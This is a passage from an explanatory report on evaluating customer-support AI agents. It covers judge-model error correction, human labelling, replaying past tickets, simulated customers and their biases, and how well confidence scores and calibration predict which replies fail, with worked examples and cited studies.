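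A rule that uses no model caught all 11 and had less of this drawback. It flags cases where the agent changed something when no change was due. A company can apply it to a replay if someone marks each ticket, or each type of request, as needing a change or not. The rule doesn't catch refunds of the wrong amount, which need a separate check.

### How judge errors distort the pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good replies and fails 60% of bad ones. The replies it passes are then a mix of most of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones:

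observed pass rate = 0.95 × true rate + 0.40 × (1 − true rate)

If the replay shows a pass rate of 85%, the company can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They point out that the raw pass rate overstates the accuracy of poor agents and understates that of good ones. For this judge, the change from overstating to understating comes at an accuracy of about 89%. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets a raw pass rate of 78.5%, while one that is right 98% of the time gets only 93.9%.

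The judge also makes improvements look smaller. If a new version raises the true rate from 80% to 90%, the observed rate rises by only 5.5 points, from 84% to 89.5%.

The distortion matters most for an agent that is nearly good enough to answer alone. Here is what the same judge does with 1,000 replies when the true error rate is 2%:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 931 | 49 | 980 |
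| Bad replies | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The grader fails 61 replies, or 6.1%, which makes the agent's error rate look about three times as high as it is. Four in five of those failures are false alarms, so a team that tries to fix them all will mostly be changing replies that had nothing wrong with them. The grader also passes eight bad replies.

The correction works only if the company knows the judge's error rates, which it has to estimate from replies that people have labelled. If few of those replies are bad, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an attempt based on three bad examples in which three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

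A weak judge makes the formula unstable however many labels there are. Im's figures imply that the judge passed about 97% of good conversations and failed only about 8% of bad ones. That makes the denominator about 0.04, so a one-percentage-point change in the observed pass rate moves the corrected rate by more than 20 points. If a judge passes everything, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

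The judge's error rates may also change when the agent does. Suppose the judge rejected 60% of the old agent's bad answers but rejects only 40% of the new agent's, because the new mistakes are more plausible. If the judge still passes 85% of all replayed answers, about 71% are actually good, but a company that reuses the old error rates will calculate 82%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with exam questions, where correcting two models' scores with shared error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

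Fiedler got steadier results from a method that starts with the share of labelled replies that people passed. It then adjusts that share according to how the judge's pass rate on the full replay differs from its pass rate on the labelled sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so with a useless judge the estimate stays close to the share that people passed.

Human labels sometimes give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct a judge. Suppose people label 200 random replies from the agent in the first example, whose true rate was 82%. Counting those labels gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Using them only to correct the judge gives a margin of about 7 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of replies. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on one chatbot benchmark was accurate enough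 to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### What people still have to label

People therefore need to label a random sample of the replies, including ones the judge passed. If they check only the replies the judge failed, they will find 12 of the bad replies in the table above and miss the eight it passed.

A random sample of 200 replies from an agent with a 2% error rate will include about four bad ones, too few to measure what share the judge catches. The company can add bad replies from elsewhere, such as earlier versions of the agent, and use them only to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction still works as long as the judge is as likely to catch those replies as the new agent's mistakes. Invented errors, such as a $4,000 refund for a lamp, are probably too easy to catch.

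The people labelling should have the policy and account data that the agent had, but not the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. The labellers should also grade some of the support workers' old replies, without being told which they are, to show how often the workers themselves would have failed.

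One person's labels aren't enough. Im and a colleague independently labelled the 120 conversations on three questions, and they disagreed about at least one question in 62 of them. The hardest question was whether the agent had followed policy. Even after they met to agree on the criteria and labelled that question again, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.306. They settled the remaining cases together and wrote down a reason for each. This is slow, but it also shows where the policy is unclear.

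A majority vote is quicker but can still be wrong. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge model with ordinary human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases. Each human label was the majority of three passes, but the judge's labels were still closer to an expert auditor's on almost every measure. A company could have two people label each reply and send the ones they disagree on to whoever knows the policy best.

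Labellers should record whether a reply contains an error separately from how serious the error is. Telling a customer that a refund will take five days when it takes seven is an error, and so is sending the refund to another customer's card. With a single pass-or-fail label, the two count the same, unless a lenient labeller passes the first because it hardly matters, which makes the measured error rate too low.

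When Stoianov and colleagues reviewed their agent's live conversations, experts found at least one error in 9.3% of them, and a separate review found critical errors in 0.7%. The launch rule applied only to critical errors, which had to stay below 5%. That agent could only look things up, so a company whose agent issues refunds would need a much stricter limit.

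## Why a past ticket cannot show how the customer would have replied

Even a perfect grader can only judge what the AI wrote. Many tickets take several messages to resolve, so the result also depends on what the customer writes back. A closed ticket shows how the customer answered the support worker, who may have asked something different from what the AI asked.

### A photo that nobody requested

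Suppose a customer writes that the base of their lamp arrived cracked and gives the order number. The support worker apologises and asks whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. The customer answers "refund, please", and the worker refunds $40.

In the replay, the agent reads the same first message but asks for a photo of the crack. If the software then plays the customer's next recorded message, the agent gets "refund, please", as if the customer had ignored the request. The agent may ask again, hand over the ticket, or refund the lamp without the photo the policy requires. A grader could mark the agent down for any of these, although the real customer never refused to send a photo.

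If asked for a photo, that customer might have sent a clear one within a minute. They might also have sent a photo that showed only a scratch, given up, or already thrown the lamp away. The ticket contains no evidence of which would have happened. More tickets will help only if some workers asked for photos in similar cases.

Recorded messages can also make the agent look better than it is. If the worker asked for the order number, the customer's next message contains it, so the agent receives the number even if it didn't ask.

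Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call this problem "policy mismatch", where a policy is the way a system chooses its replies. In their example, the original system asked a customer looking for an Indian restaurant about price, and the customer said "Expensive would be great." The system being tested asks which part of town the customer prefers, but still gets the answer about price.

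One booking system in the study completed 85.4% of its tasks with recorded customer messages and 91.0% with a simulated customer. It ranked first of three systems with the recorded messages but second with the simulated customer. The mismatch between the recorded messages and the system's replies probably explains part of the rise, but the simulated customer may also have been easier to deal with than a real one.

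### Scoring only the next message

The simplest way to avoid the mismatch is to stop after one reply. The company scores the agent's reply at each cut, then discards it. The next test starts again from the real conversation, so every customer message still follows the message it answered.

Testing on past tickets measures how often the agent's next reply is right when support workers have handled everything up to that point. In live use, the agent has to continue from its own earlier replies. Suppose each reply is right 95% of the time and a ticket needs four. If the errors are independent, the agent gets through about 81% of such tickets (0.95⁴) without a mistake. The test can't show whether it would recover in the other 19%.

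A past ticket also can't show whether asking for the photo was worthwhile. A judge model may rate the request as reasonable, but the company still won't know how many customers would send a usable photo. A customer may give up if the agent asks for a photo, then the delivery date, then a photo of the box, even though each request seems reasonable on its own.

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested how well next-reply scores predict live results for an assistant at Meta. They scored replies at 4,832 fixed points in old conversations, then compared the predictions with live experiments that measured how much people used the assistant. Eight of these experiments, with 113 comparisons between versions, ran after the method was final. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real changes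 that the method caught.

The full method scored 81.1%, while the reply scores alone got 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. All 31 errors came from comparing models of different capability, and the full method had information about which model was more capable. When the models were in the same tier, the full method scored 66.7% and the reply scores alone got 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Engagement also differs from correctness, since a customer who gets the right answer about a refund may have no reason to come back.

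Adding a few simulated turns seemed to help. In a separate set of 130 comparisons, F1 rose from 68.2% with no continuation to 81.9% with three turns, then fell to 76.2% with eight. The first few turns may reveal problems that aren't visible in the opening reply, while the simulator's own errors build up in later turns. But on a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns added only 6.6 points, with an uncertainty range from −6.7 to 23.7.

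Where to cut the conversation also matters. Li and colleagues used a language model to pick the moments when a reply could most affect the user's progress. With only 100 test cases, this selection reached an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for randomly chosen moments. The model had access to the rest of each conversation, so it may have picked moments whose importance was clear only in hindsight.

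### Reweighting old conversations

Off-policy evaluation is a way to estimate how well a new decision-maker would do from records of an old one. It keeps the old conversations and their real outcomes, but gives more weight to those that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. For a conversation with T replies, the weight is a product over turns:

w = [p_new(a₁ | h₁) / p_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [p_new(a_T | h_T) / p_old(a_T | h_T)]

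Here a₁ is the first reply and h₁ is the conversation before it, and so on up to turn T. The top of each fraction is the chance that the new agent would write that reply, and the bottom is the chance that the old one would. The probabilities of the customer's messages cancel out of the formula because a customer who has seen the same conversation should respond in the same way whichever agent wrote it. To estimate the new agent's success rate, the company multiplies each outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) by its weight and takes the average.

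Suppose an old chatbot handled 100 damage claims. It asked for a photo in a random half of them and decided the other half at once. It settled 40 of the first 50 claims correctly and 20 of the second 50. The new agent would ask for a photo 90% of the time. Each conversation with a photo request gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each of the others gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is

(40 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 76%

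This weighting works well for a single choice. With five such choices in a row, the weights range from 0.0003 to about 19, so a few conversations largely determine the result. By a standard approximation, 1,000 of these conversations provide as much information as about 84 unweighted ones. With ten choices, that number falls to about seven.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), no method can avoid this growth in general without extra assumptions.

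Support tickets are even harder, because a worker writes free text instead of choosing between two options with known odds. Nobody knows the chance that this worker would write "Would you like a refund or a replacement?" in exactly those words. Any exact sentence is extremely unlikely from either the worker or the agent, and the ratio of their probabilities can differ enormously between two sentences that mean the same thing. If no worker ever asked for a photo, there is also no conversation with that request to give more weight to.

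Workers may also act on information that isn't in the ticket. If they ask for photos only when a customer seems suspicious, those claims will go badly more often, and the method will wrongly treat the photo request as the cause.

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate the weights without knowing how the old system chose its replies. But the method needs old conversations that resemble the new agent's. The researchers had 402,038 flight-booking conversations between people but didn't use them for the evaluation, because human sellers almost always book the right ticket and chatbots often don't. Instead, 20 people talked to 24 chatbots, and the researchers estimated each chatbot's score from conversations with the other 23. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the real scores. In a test on casual chat, the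 average correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when the researchers removed data from the most similar chatbots. A company might therefore use this method to compare a new version of its agent with earlier ones, but not to judge its first agent from tickets answered by workers.

Another approach is to ignore the wording and reweight only a few broad choices. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, recorded which tool a health coach used, if any, and whether its reply was concise or detailed. A help desk could do the same with "refund", "ask for a photo" and "hand over". This could help it decide how often to ask for photos, but wouldn't show whether a particular reply was true. Ozolcer and Bae studied only seven users. They scored each turn separately and don't claim to measure the value of a whole conversation.

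*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) drops the weights and instead trains a model to generate what would have happened next. In customer support, the model would simulate the customer's replies.

### Continuing the ticket with a simulated customer

A simulated customer can answer the request for a photo. The tester gives a language model the opening message and some facts about the customer, and the model writes the customer's later replies. It is hard to choose facts that don't reveal how the old conversation ended.

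Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, examine a common way to build simulators. Researchers have a model read each old conversation to the end and label it, for example as "frustrated customer", then train the simulator to write customer messages that fit the label. But the customer may have become frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful. A simulator given that label will produce angry messages even when the new agent does everything right. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because information about the end of the conversation affects the messages before it.

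They illustrate it with a shopping agent that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The label records whether the customer bought, so in the training data it always matches the outcome, whichever item the agent recommended. The simulator therefore learns to predict the outcome from the label and ignore the recommendation.

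A new agent that always recommends the good item has a true success rate of 0.8. But the tester draws labels at their old frequency, so half the simulated customers buy and the simulator reports 0.5. It would also report 0.5 for an agent that always recommended the bad item, even though that agent's true rate is 0.2, so the test can't distinguish the best possible agent from the worst.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version. The simulated probability of a conversation differs from the true one by this factor, averaged over the labels that the conversation could receive:

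product over turns of P(label | conversation before the agent's reply) / P(label | conversation including the reply)

In the old agent's data, the probability of the label "bought" was 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the agent recommended the good item. The factor is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so successful conversations about the good item appear only 62.5% as often as they should. The factor is always 1 only if the agent's replies never change the probability of the label.

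A company can make the same mistake with a single ticket. If it summarises the lamp ticket as "customer gets annoyed and gives up", the simulated customer may give up on an agent that replies in seconds, even though the real customer gave up because a worker took two days to reply.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Use only facts that were fixed before the conversation.** The lamp's owner has a cracked base, wants the money back and has little patience.
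- **Update the customer's state at every turn.** The simulator decides how annoyed the customer is from the conversation so far, then writes the message. Annoyance can then grow or fade depending on what the agent does.
- **Tell the simulator which agent it is talking to.** During training, the simulator also sees the agent's instructions, so it can learn how customers respond to different agents. This requires conversations with several agents.

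The last two worked well together in a test on shopping conversations. With a very terse agent that was not in the training data, real people wrote 11.7 words per message, and 11.9% of their behaviour was negative in tone. The simulator that combined the two methods was close to this, at 11.8 words and 12.2% negative. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per message, with 26.8% negative.

But a simulator without the bias can still be unrealistic in other ways. Real users refined their request step by step in 48.4% of a set of general chatbot conversations. The simulator that updated its state at every turn did this in only 30.2% of its conversations, barely more than the 28.7% for a standard simulator.

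### How simulated customers differ from people

The best comparison of simulated customers with people comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a public test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent.

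The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose models as simulators than with people. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people or users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

One task involved sending back an air purifier. The person playing the customer answered the agent's identity check with just "Daiki Johnson 80273", a name and a ZIP code, and later couldn't say which order it was. The exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. An agent tested this way rarely has to deal with customers who leave things out.

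More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and a better prompt didn't help much either. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but also too uncertain. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The success rates above come from an automatic check of the final account data. People often disagreed with this check, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement arises because the check can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. But customers can be wrong too, since someone who hears that a refund went through may not notice that it was for the wrong order. So although the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% shows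 that simulators change the result, neither figure measures the share of customers who got what they needed.

The participants were also acting. They were paid to pursue a goal that somebody else had chosen, and none of them actually had a broken air purifier. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to remove conversations in which participants hadn't followed the instructions or made a reasonable effort. That makes sense for a controlled study, but it may have removed the conversations most like those of customers who give up. The participants all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language.

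In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They also tested several simulators on all 115 retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a company that switched simulators could wrongly conclude that its agent had improved.

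Simulated results were also an inaccurate measure of which tasks were hard. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Part of the difference between simulated and human results may be chance, because five runs give a rough estimate, and tasks chosen for extreme results tend to look less extreme when tested again.

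That explanation doesn't account for the differences between groups, because all the groups did tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An overall success rate from simulation would not show these differences. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

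Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They traced 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulators. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A company that studies only simulated failures will probably spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping confused customers.

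### Customers who lose interest

Actors with assigned goals can't show how often real customers lose interest. Chen (2026) avoids this problem in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* by studying people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. They chatted with an AI agent that sold a matchmaking service in China, and 793 of the 2,790 conversations ended in a payment.

Chen cut a sample of 374 conversations at up to three points each and had a language model write the customer's next message. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?" A second model labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share that showed the customer considering a purchase was 21.9% for real messages and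 40.1% for simulated ones.

On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, the simulator overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 steps and buyers' interest by 0.09. Chen then told the simulator that it could act uninterested or impatient. With that instruction, it overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.10 steps and understated buyers' interest by 0.19. Chen concludes that the instruction only shifted the error, because the simulator still could not identify which customers should lose interest.

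This conclusion has a problem, because even a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Two customers might have identical conversations until one writes "busy" and never pays, while the other asks about the price and pays. A perfect simulator has only the shared history to work from, so it should produce each reply half the time for both customers. Its replies will then seem too keen for the non-buyer and too resistant for the buyer. To pass Chen's test, it would need information about the outcome in advance, which is the look-ahead that Tennenholtz and colleagues warn against.

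A fairer test is the average error across the real mix of customers, about 28% of whom paid. By that measure, the original simulator overstated customers' interest by about 0.31 steps and the instructed one by about 0.02. Chen's data show that an ordinary simulator overstates interest, but they also suggest that a simple instruction can fix much of this on average. The results come from sales in one country, and no person checked the model's labels.

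Most support customers already want something, so they may be less likely than sales prospects to stop replying. But a customer who has to find a receipt, photograph a lamp and repeat an order number may well give up, and a simulator that generates customer replies too readily will understate how often this happens.

Old tickets can help a company check its simulator, since they show how customers answered its workers. *When AI plays the customer*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam, proposes comparing simulated customers with real records that were not used to build them, including chats that customers abandoned after one message. Tallam would also check whether the version of an agent that does better in simulation also does better in real conversations. A simulator that passes this check can help a company choose between versions even if its success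 rates are too high.

### Which tickets replay well

A ticket replays well when one reply can settle it and the opening message contains everything the agent needs.

| Ticket | What a replay can show |
|---|---|
| "Do you ship to Norway?" | Whether the answer is right |
| A cracked lamp, with the order number and a photo in the first message | Whether the agent makes the right decision |
| A cracked lamp, with a photo that the worker requested later | The decision, if the tester supplies the photo when the agent asks |
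| A cracked lamp, with no photo anywhere in the ticket | Whether asking for one was reasonable, but not what happens next |
| A lamp that flickers for an unknown reason | The first question, since each answer determines the next one |
| A customer disputing a refused refund | The first reply, but not whether the customer accepts it, argues or leaves |

*Data Collection for Interactive Learning through the Dialog* (2016) extends the approach in the third row. Its dataset contains every piece of information that a system might request, and the test reveals only what the system asks for. A help desk can do this with photos, order numbers and dates that appear later in a ticket. It still has to assume that the customer would have given the AI the same information they gave the human worker, and just as willingly.

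The number of replies a complaint needs depends as much on the agent's behaviour as on the ticket. An agent that refunds cheap items at once may need one reply, while an agent that asks for proof may need four for the same complaint. The company should therefore sort the tickets after the replay, separately counting those where the agent asked for something the ticket doesn't contain.

Suppose the agent gives a complete answer to 300 of 500 tickets and gets 285 of them right. On the other 200, it asks the customer a question whose answer isn't in the old ticket. In the replay, the agent's success rate on the first 300 is 95%. Across all 500, the rate could be anywhere from 57%, if all 200 unfinished tickets would have failed, to 97%, if all would have succeeded. Simulating the customers' replies can help estimate the overall rate, but measuring it requires a live trial.

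## What a confidence score measures and how well it predicts failure

A replay shows how often the agent was right, but only after someone has graded its replies. A new reply has no grade, so the routing software needs a number that it can compute immediately and that is lower when the reply is wrong. Vendors call several different numbers "confidence". If the help desk shows 0.92 next to a reply that promises a refund for the cracked lamp, the 0.92 may describe the customer's question, the help article, the wording of the reply or the model's rating of its own answer.

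### Where the number comes from

The oldest kind of score comes from an intent classifier, a model that sorts each message into one of a company's listed requests, such as "return process" or "refund inquiry". It is confidence that the classifier chose the right label. Zendesk gives 60 out of 100 as the default threshold in its documentation. A message that scores 60 or more triggers the matched intent, along with its replies and actions. Below 60, the customer gets a default reply, or in ticket automation no reply at all unless the company has set one up. Zendesk warns that an intent above the threshold can still be the wrong one. (A separate Zendesk setting, with a default range of 50 to 70, concerns which messages to use for retraining and is easy to mistake for the threshold.)

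The threshold of 60 applies to an older type of agent. In *Zendesk AI agent intent confidence thresholds in 2026*, Putri points out that Zendesk's newer agents follow generative procedures and separate escalation rules, and warns against assuming that the intent threshold governs them. Where the threshold does apply, it covers only the first step, identifying what the customer wants. A classifier can correctly label the lamp owner's message as a refund request with 99% confidence, and the agent can still quote a return policy that the shop dropped last month.

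Similarity scores come from the search for help articles, in which the software turns the question and each article into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. A close match to the refund article shows that the question is about refunds, but not whether the shop owes this customer one. An article that says "refunds within 14 days" will match a request on day 10 and a request on day 40 about equally well. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) describes this failure, in which a document that breaks a condition in the question still scores highly because it covers the right subject. It also reports that the gap between the best document's score and the rest was a better sign of a successful search than the best score itself.

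Comparing the finished answer with the retrieved text may not help either. *AB-RAG* (2026) tried this on short factual answers and found that the score mostly reflected how much the two texts differed in length and detail. Several other versions of the score also failed. According to the vendor Fini, most scores in support products mix retrieval similarity with some of the other signals, so 0.7 means different things in different products.

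Token probabilities come from inside the language model, which writes in short pieces of text called tokens and gives each a probability. The usual score is their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

A score based on token probabilities measures the model's confidence in its wording. "I've refunded the lamp" and "Your refund is on its way" split the probability between them even though they promise the same thing. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows an airline agent that correctly refused to cancel a booking but had low token probabilities on the correct tool calls and on the words that stated the rule behind the refusal.

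Token probabilities work better when the model picks from a short list, because the wording can't vary. *LoMASA* (2026) tests a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers. The probabilities of the options differed from the share of right decisions by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the confidence that the same model stated in words was off by 12.5 points. A support agent could likewise choose between "refund", "ask for a photo" and "hand over" before writing its reply, although the score would apply only to that choice, not to the truth of the reply.

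Stated confidence is the easiest to get, since the company only has to ask the model how sure it is. The number is the model's prediction about its own work, and it tends to be very high. *RefusalBench* (2025) had models answer from supplied documents, or refuse if the documents weren't good enough. The models gave between 73% and 99% of their responses the highest confidence level, 90–100%. At that level, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%.

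Another method runs the agent several times on the same ticket and measures how often the runs agree. This score measures the agent's consistency, so it can reveal when the agent is guessing but not when it makes the same mistake every time. For example, if the help article gives the wrong refund window, the agent will repeat that error in every run.

Finally, a separate checker, such as a judge model, can score the reply. This score measures how right the reply looks to the checker, which can miss errors, as Im's judge did. A company can also train a checker on labelled replies. *Pinocchio* (2026) found many cases in which a model stated 100% confidence but a trained checker put the chance of a right answer below 1%, and the model was wrong in all of them. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*,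 trained a checker on whether support workers had accepted or corrected the AI's suggestions.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can predict the error rate accurately without showing which replies are wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 85 of 100 replies are right. A score of 0.85 for every reply is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because any threshold sends either all the replies or none. Now suppose each right reply scores 0.99 and each wrong one scores 0.98. These scores imply one or two errors instead of 15, but a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 sends all the right replies and holds back all the wrong ones.

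The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the replies into bands by score and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of replies in each band:

ECE = Σ (replies in band / all replies) × |share right in band − average score in band|

The first score has an ECE of 0. The second score averages 0.9885, but only 85% of the replies are right, so its ECE is about 0.14 if both its values fall into one band from 0.9 to 1.

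AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reply scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the first score and 1 for the second.

Tied confidence scores are common in practice. *Beveridge* (2026), which tests models built to make decisions with calibrated probabilities, reports that general-purpose language models gave the same top confidence score to between 23% and 67% of their answers. No threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones when their scores are the same.

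In the same paper's customer-support example, one model labelled 85.6% of support requests correctly and another 88.0%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the first would handle 72.6% of requests and get 95.0% of those right. The second, which had no training on such requests, would handle 98.8% and get 88.3% of those right. So at this threshold the less accurate model makes fewer mistakes on the requests it handles, although a higher threshold might improve the second model's results.

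AUROC can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 90 of 100 replies are right and 10 are wrong. Score A ranks nine of the wrong replies at the bottom and the tenth at the top. Score B ranks all ten wrong replies just above the lowest nine right ones. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.9. If the company sends the highest-scoring replies first, it can send 81 without an error using score B, but the first reply it sends using score A is wrong.

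*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calls such confidently wrong cases the central failure of agents that decide for themselves when to escalate, and advises companies to calibrate the score before they tune a threshold. This is good advice when the scores are simply too high, but ordinary recalibration keeps the replies in the same order. Moving a wrong reply down from the top of the list requires a new source of information.

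### Recalibrating with replay results

Once people have labelled a sample of replayed replies, the company can look up how often each score turned out to be right. Suppose it has 1,000 labelled replies, 850 of them right:

| Original score | Replies | Right | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 564 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 to 0.949 | 250 | 205 | 0.82 |
| Below 0.90 | 150 | 81 | 0.54 |

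A new reply that scores 0.92 then gets 0.82. The bands are crude, so companies often fit a smooth curve instead. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled replies:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × old score + b))

Simple recalibration completely corrects the second of the two extreme scores by changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0. It leaves the first score at 0.85 for every reply.

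In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own solutions to 100 programming tasks. It gave them a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% succeeded. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, bringing the average score close to the actual success rate. But the AUROC was only 0.58, which Platt scaling can't raise, so the corrected scores were still of little use for predicting which solutions would fail.

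Using separate curves for different kinds of request can also improve discrimination, because it can change the order of the replies. Suppose replies that score 0.9 are right 97% of the time on delivery questions but 70% of the time on damage claims. Separate curves would rank these damage claims below the delivery questions, whereas a single curve would give them all the same score.

The accuracy of the recalibrated score depends on the labels used to fit it. If the labels come from a judge model, the score will predict whether the judge would pass a reply. If old answers leaked into the replay, the agent did better than it would on new tickets, and the recalibrated scores will be too high. The company should also fit the curve on some tickets and check it on others, since a curve can fit the quirks of one sample.

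### How well the scores rank failures

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for customer support. Bouchard and Chauhan tested agents built on five models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3. The agents worked on 200 tool-use tasks from the BFCL-v4 benchmark and on customer-service tasks in retail (114), airline (50) and telecom (114) from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

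The agent attempted each task once at a setting that makes its choices nearly repeatable, and the benchmark recorded whether it succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan then tested how well different scores predicted that result. For the agreement scores, they ran each task three more times with more randomness.

| Type of score | Extra cost per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None, if the model provides them | 0.628 | 0.725 |
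| The model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs and six checks by a small model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to a judge model | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Each type includes one or more scoring formulas, and the mean uses whichever did best for each model and domain. A company that had to choose a formula in advance would probably do worse than these means.

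A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.7 helps modestly. Suppose 10% of replies are wrong and the company holds back the 20% with the lowest scores. If the scores of right and wrong replies follow bell curves of the same width, the score catches about 42% of the errors, and the error rate among the replies sent falls from 10% to about 7%. With an AUROC of 0.9, it would fall to about 3%.

Some scores ranked failures above successes. Of 240 AUROC results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. For 21 of those, the whole uncertainty interval was below 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Small changes in how a score was calculated could reverse its ranking. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, averaging the probability of the agent's action over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using the first step alone gave 0.228. One formula worked well for gpt-4o-mini on retail, but on telecom, holding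 back the runs it scored lowest left a worse set than holding back runs at random.

Agreement between runs could also mislead. In the customer-service domains, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of comparisons between two successful runs, but also in 40% of comparisons between two failed runs. An agent that often fails the same way can therefore look confident. gpt-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 0.342 for those tasks.

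Most of the small differences in the table could be due to chance. The margin of error was typically about 0.10 either way, and about 0.17 in the eight combinations of model and domain that had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

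The agreement scores are also hard to use in a live conversation. Macha quotes $0.40 a ticket for a test run, so three extra runs would cost $1.20, more than Fin charges for a resolution. A real customer can't have the same conversation four times. Bouchard and Chauhan's extra runs used a simulated customer, whose changing answers also affected the score.

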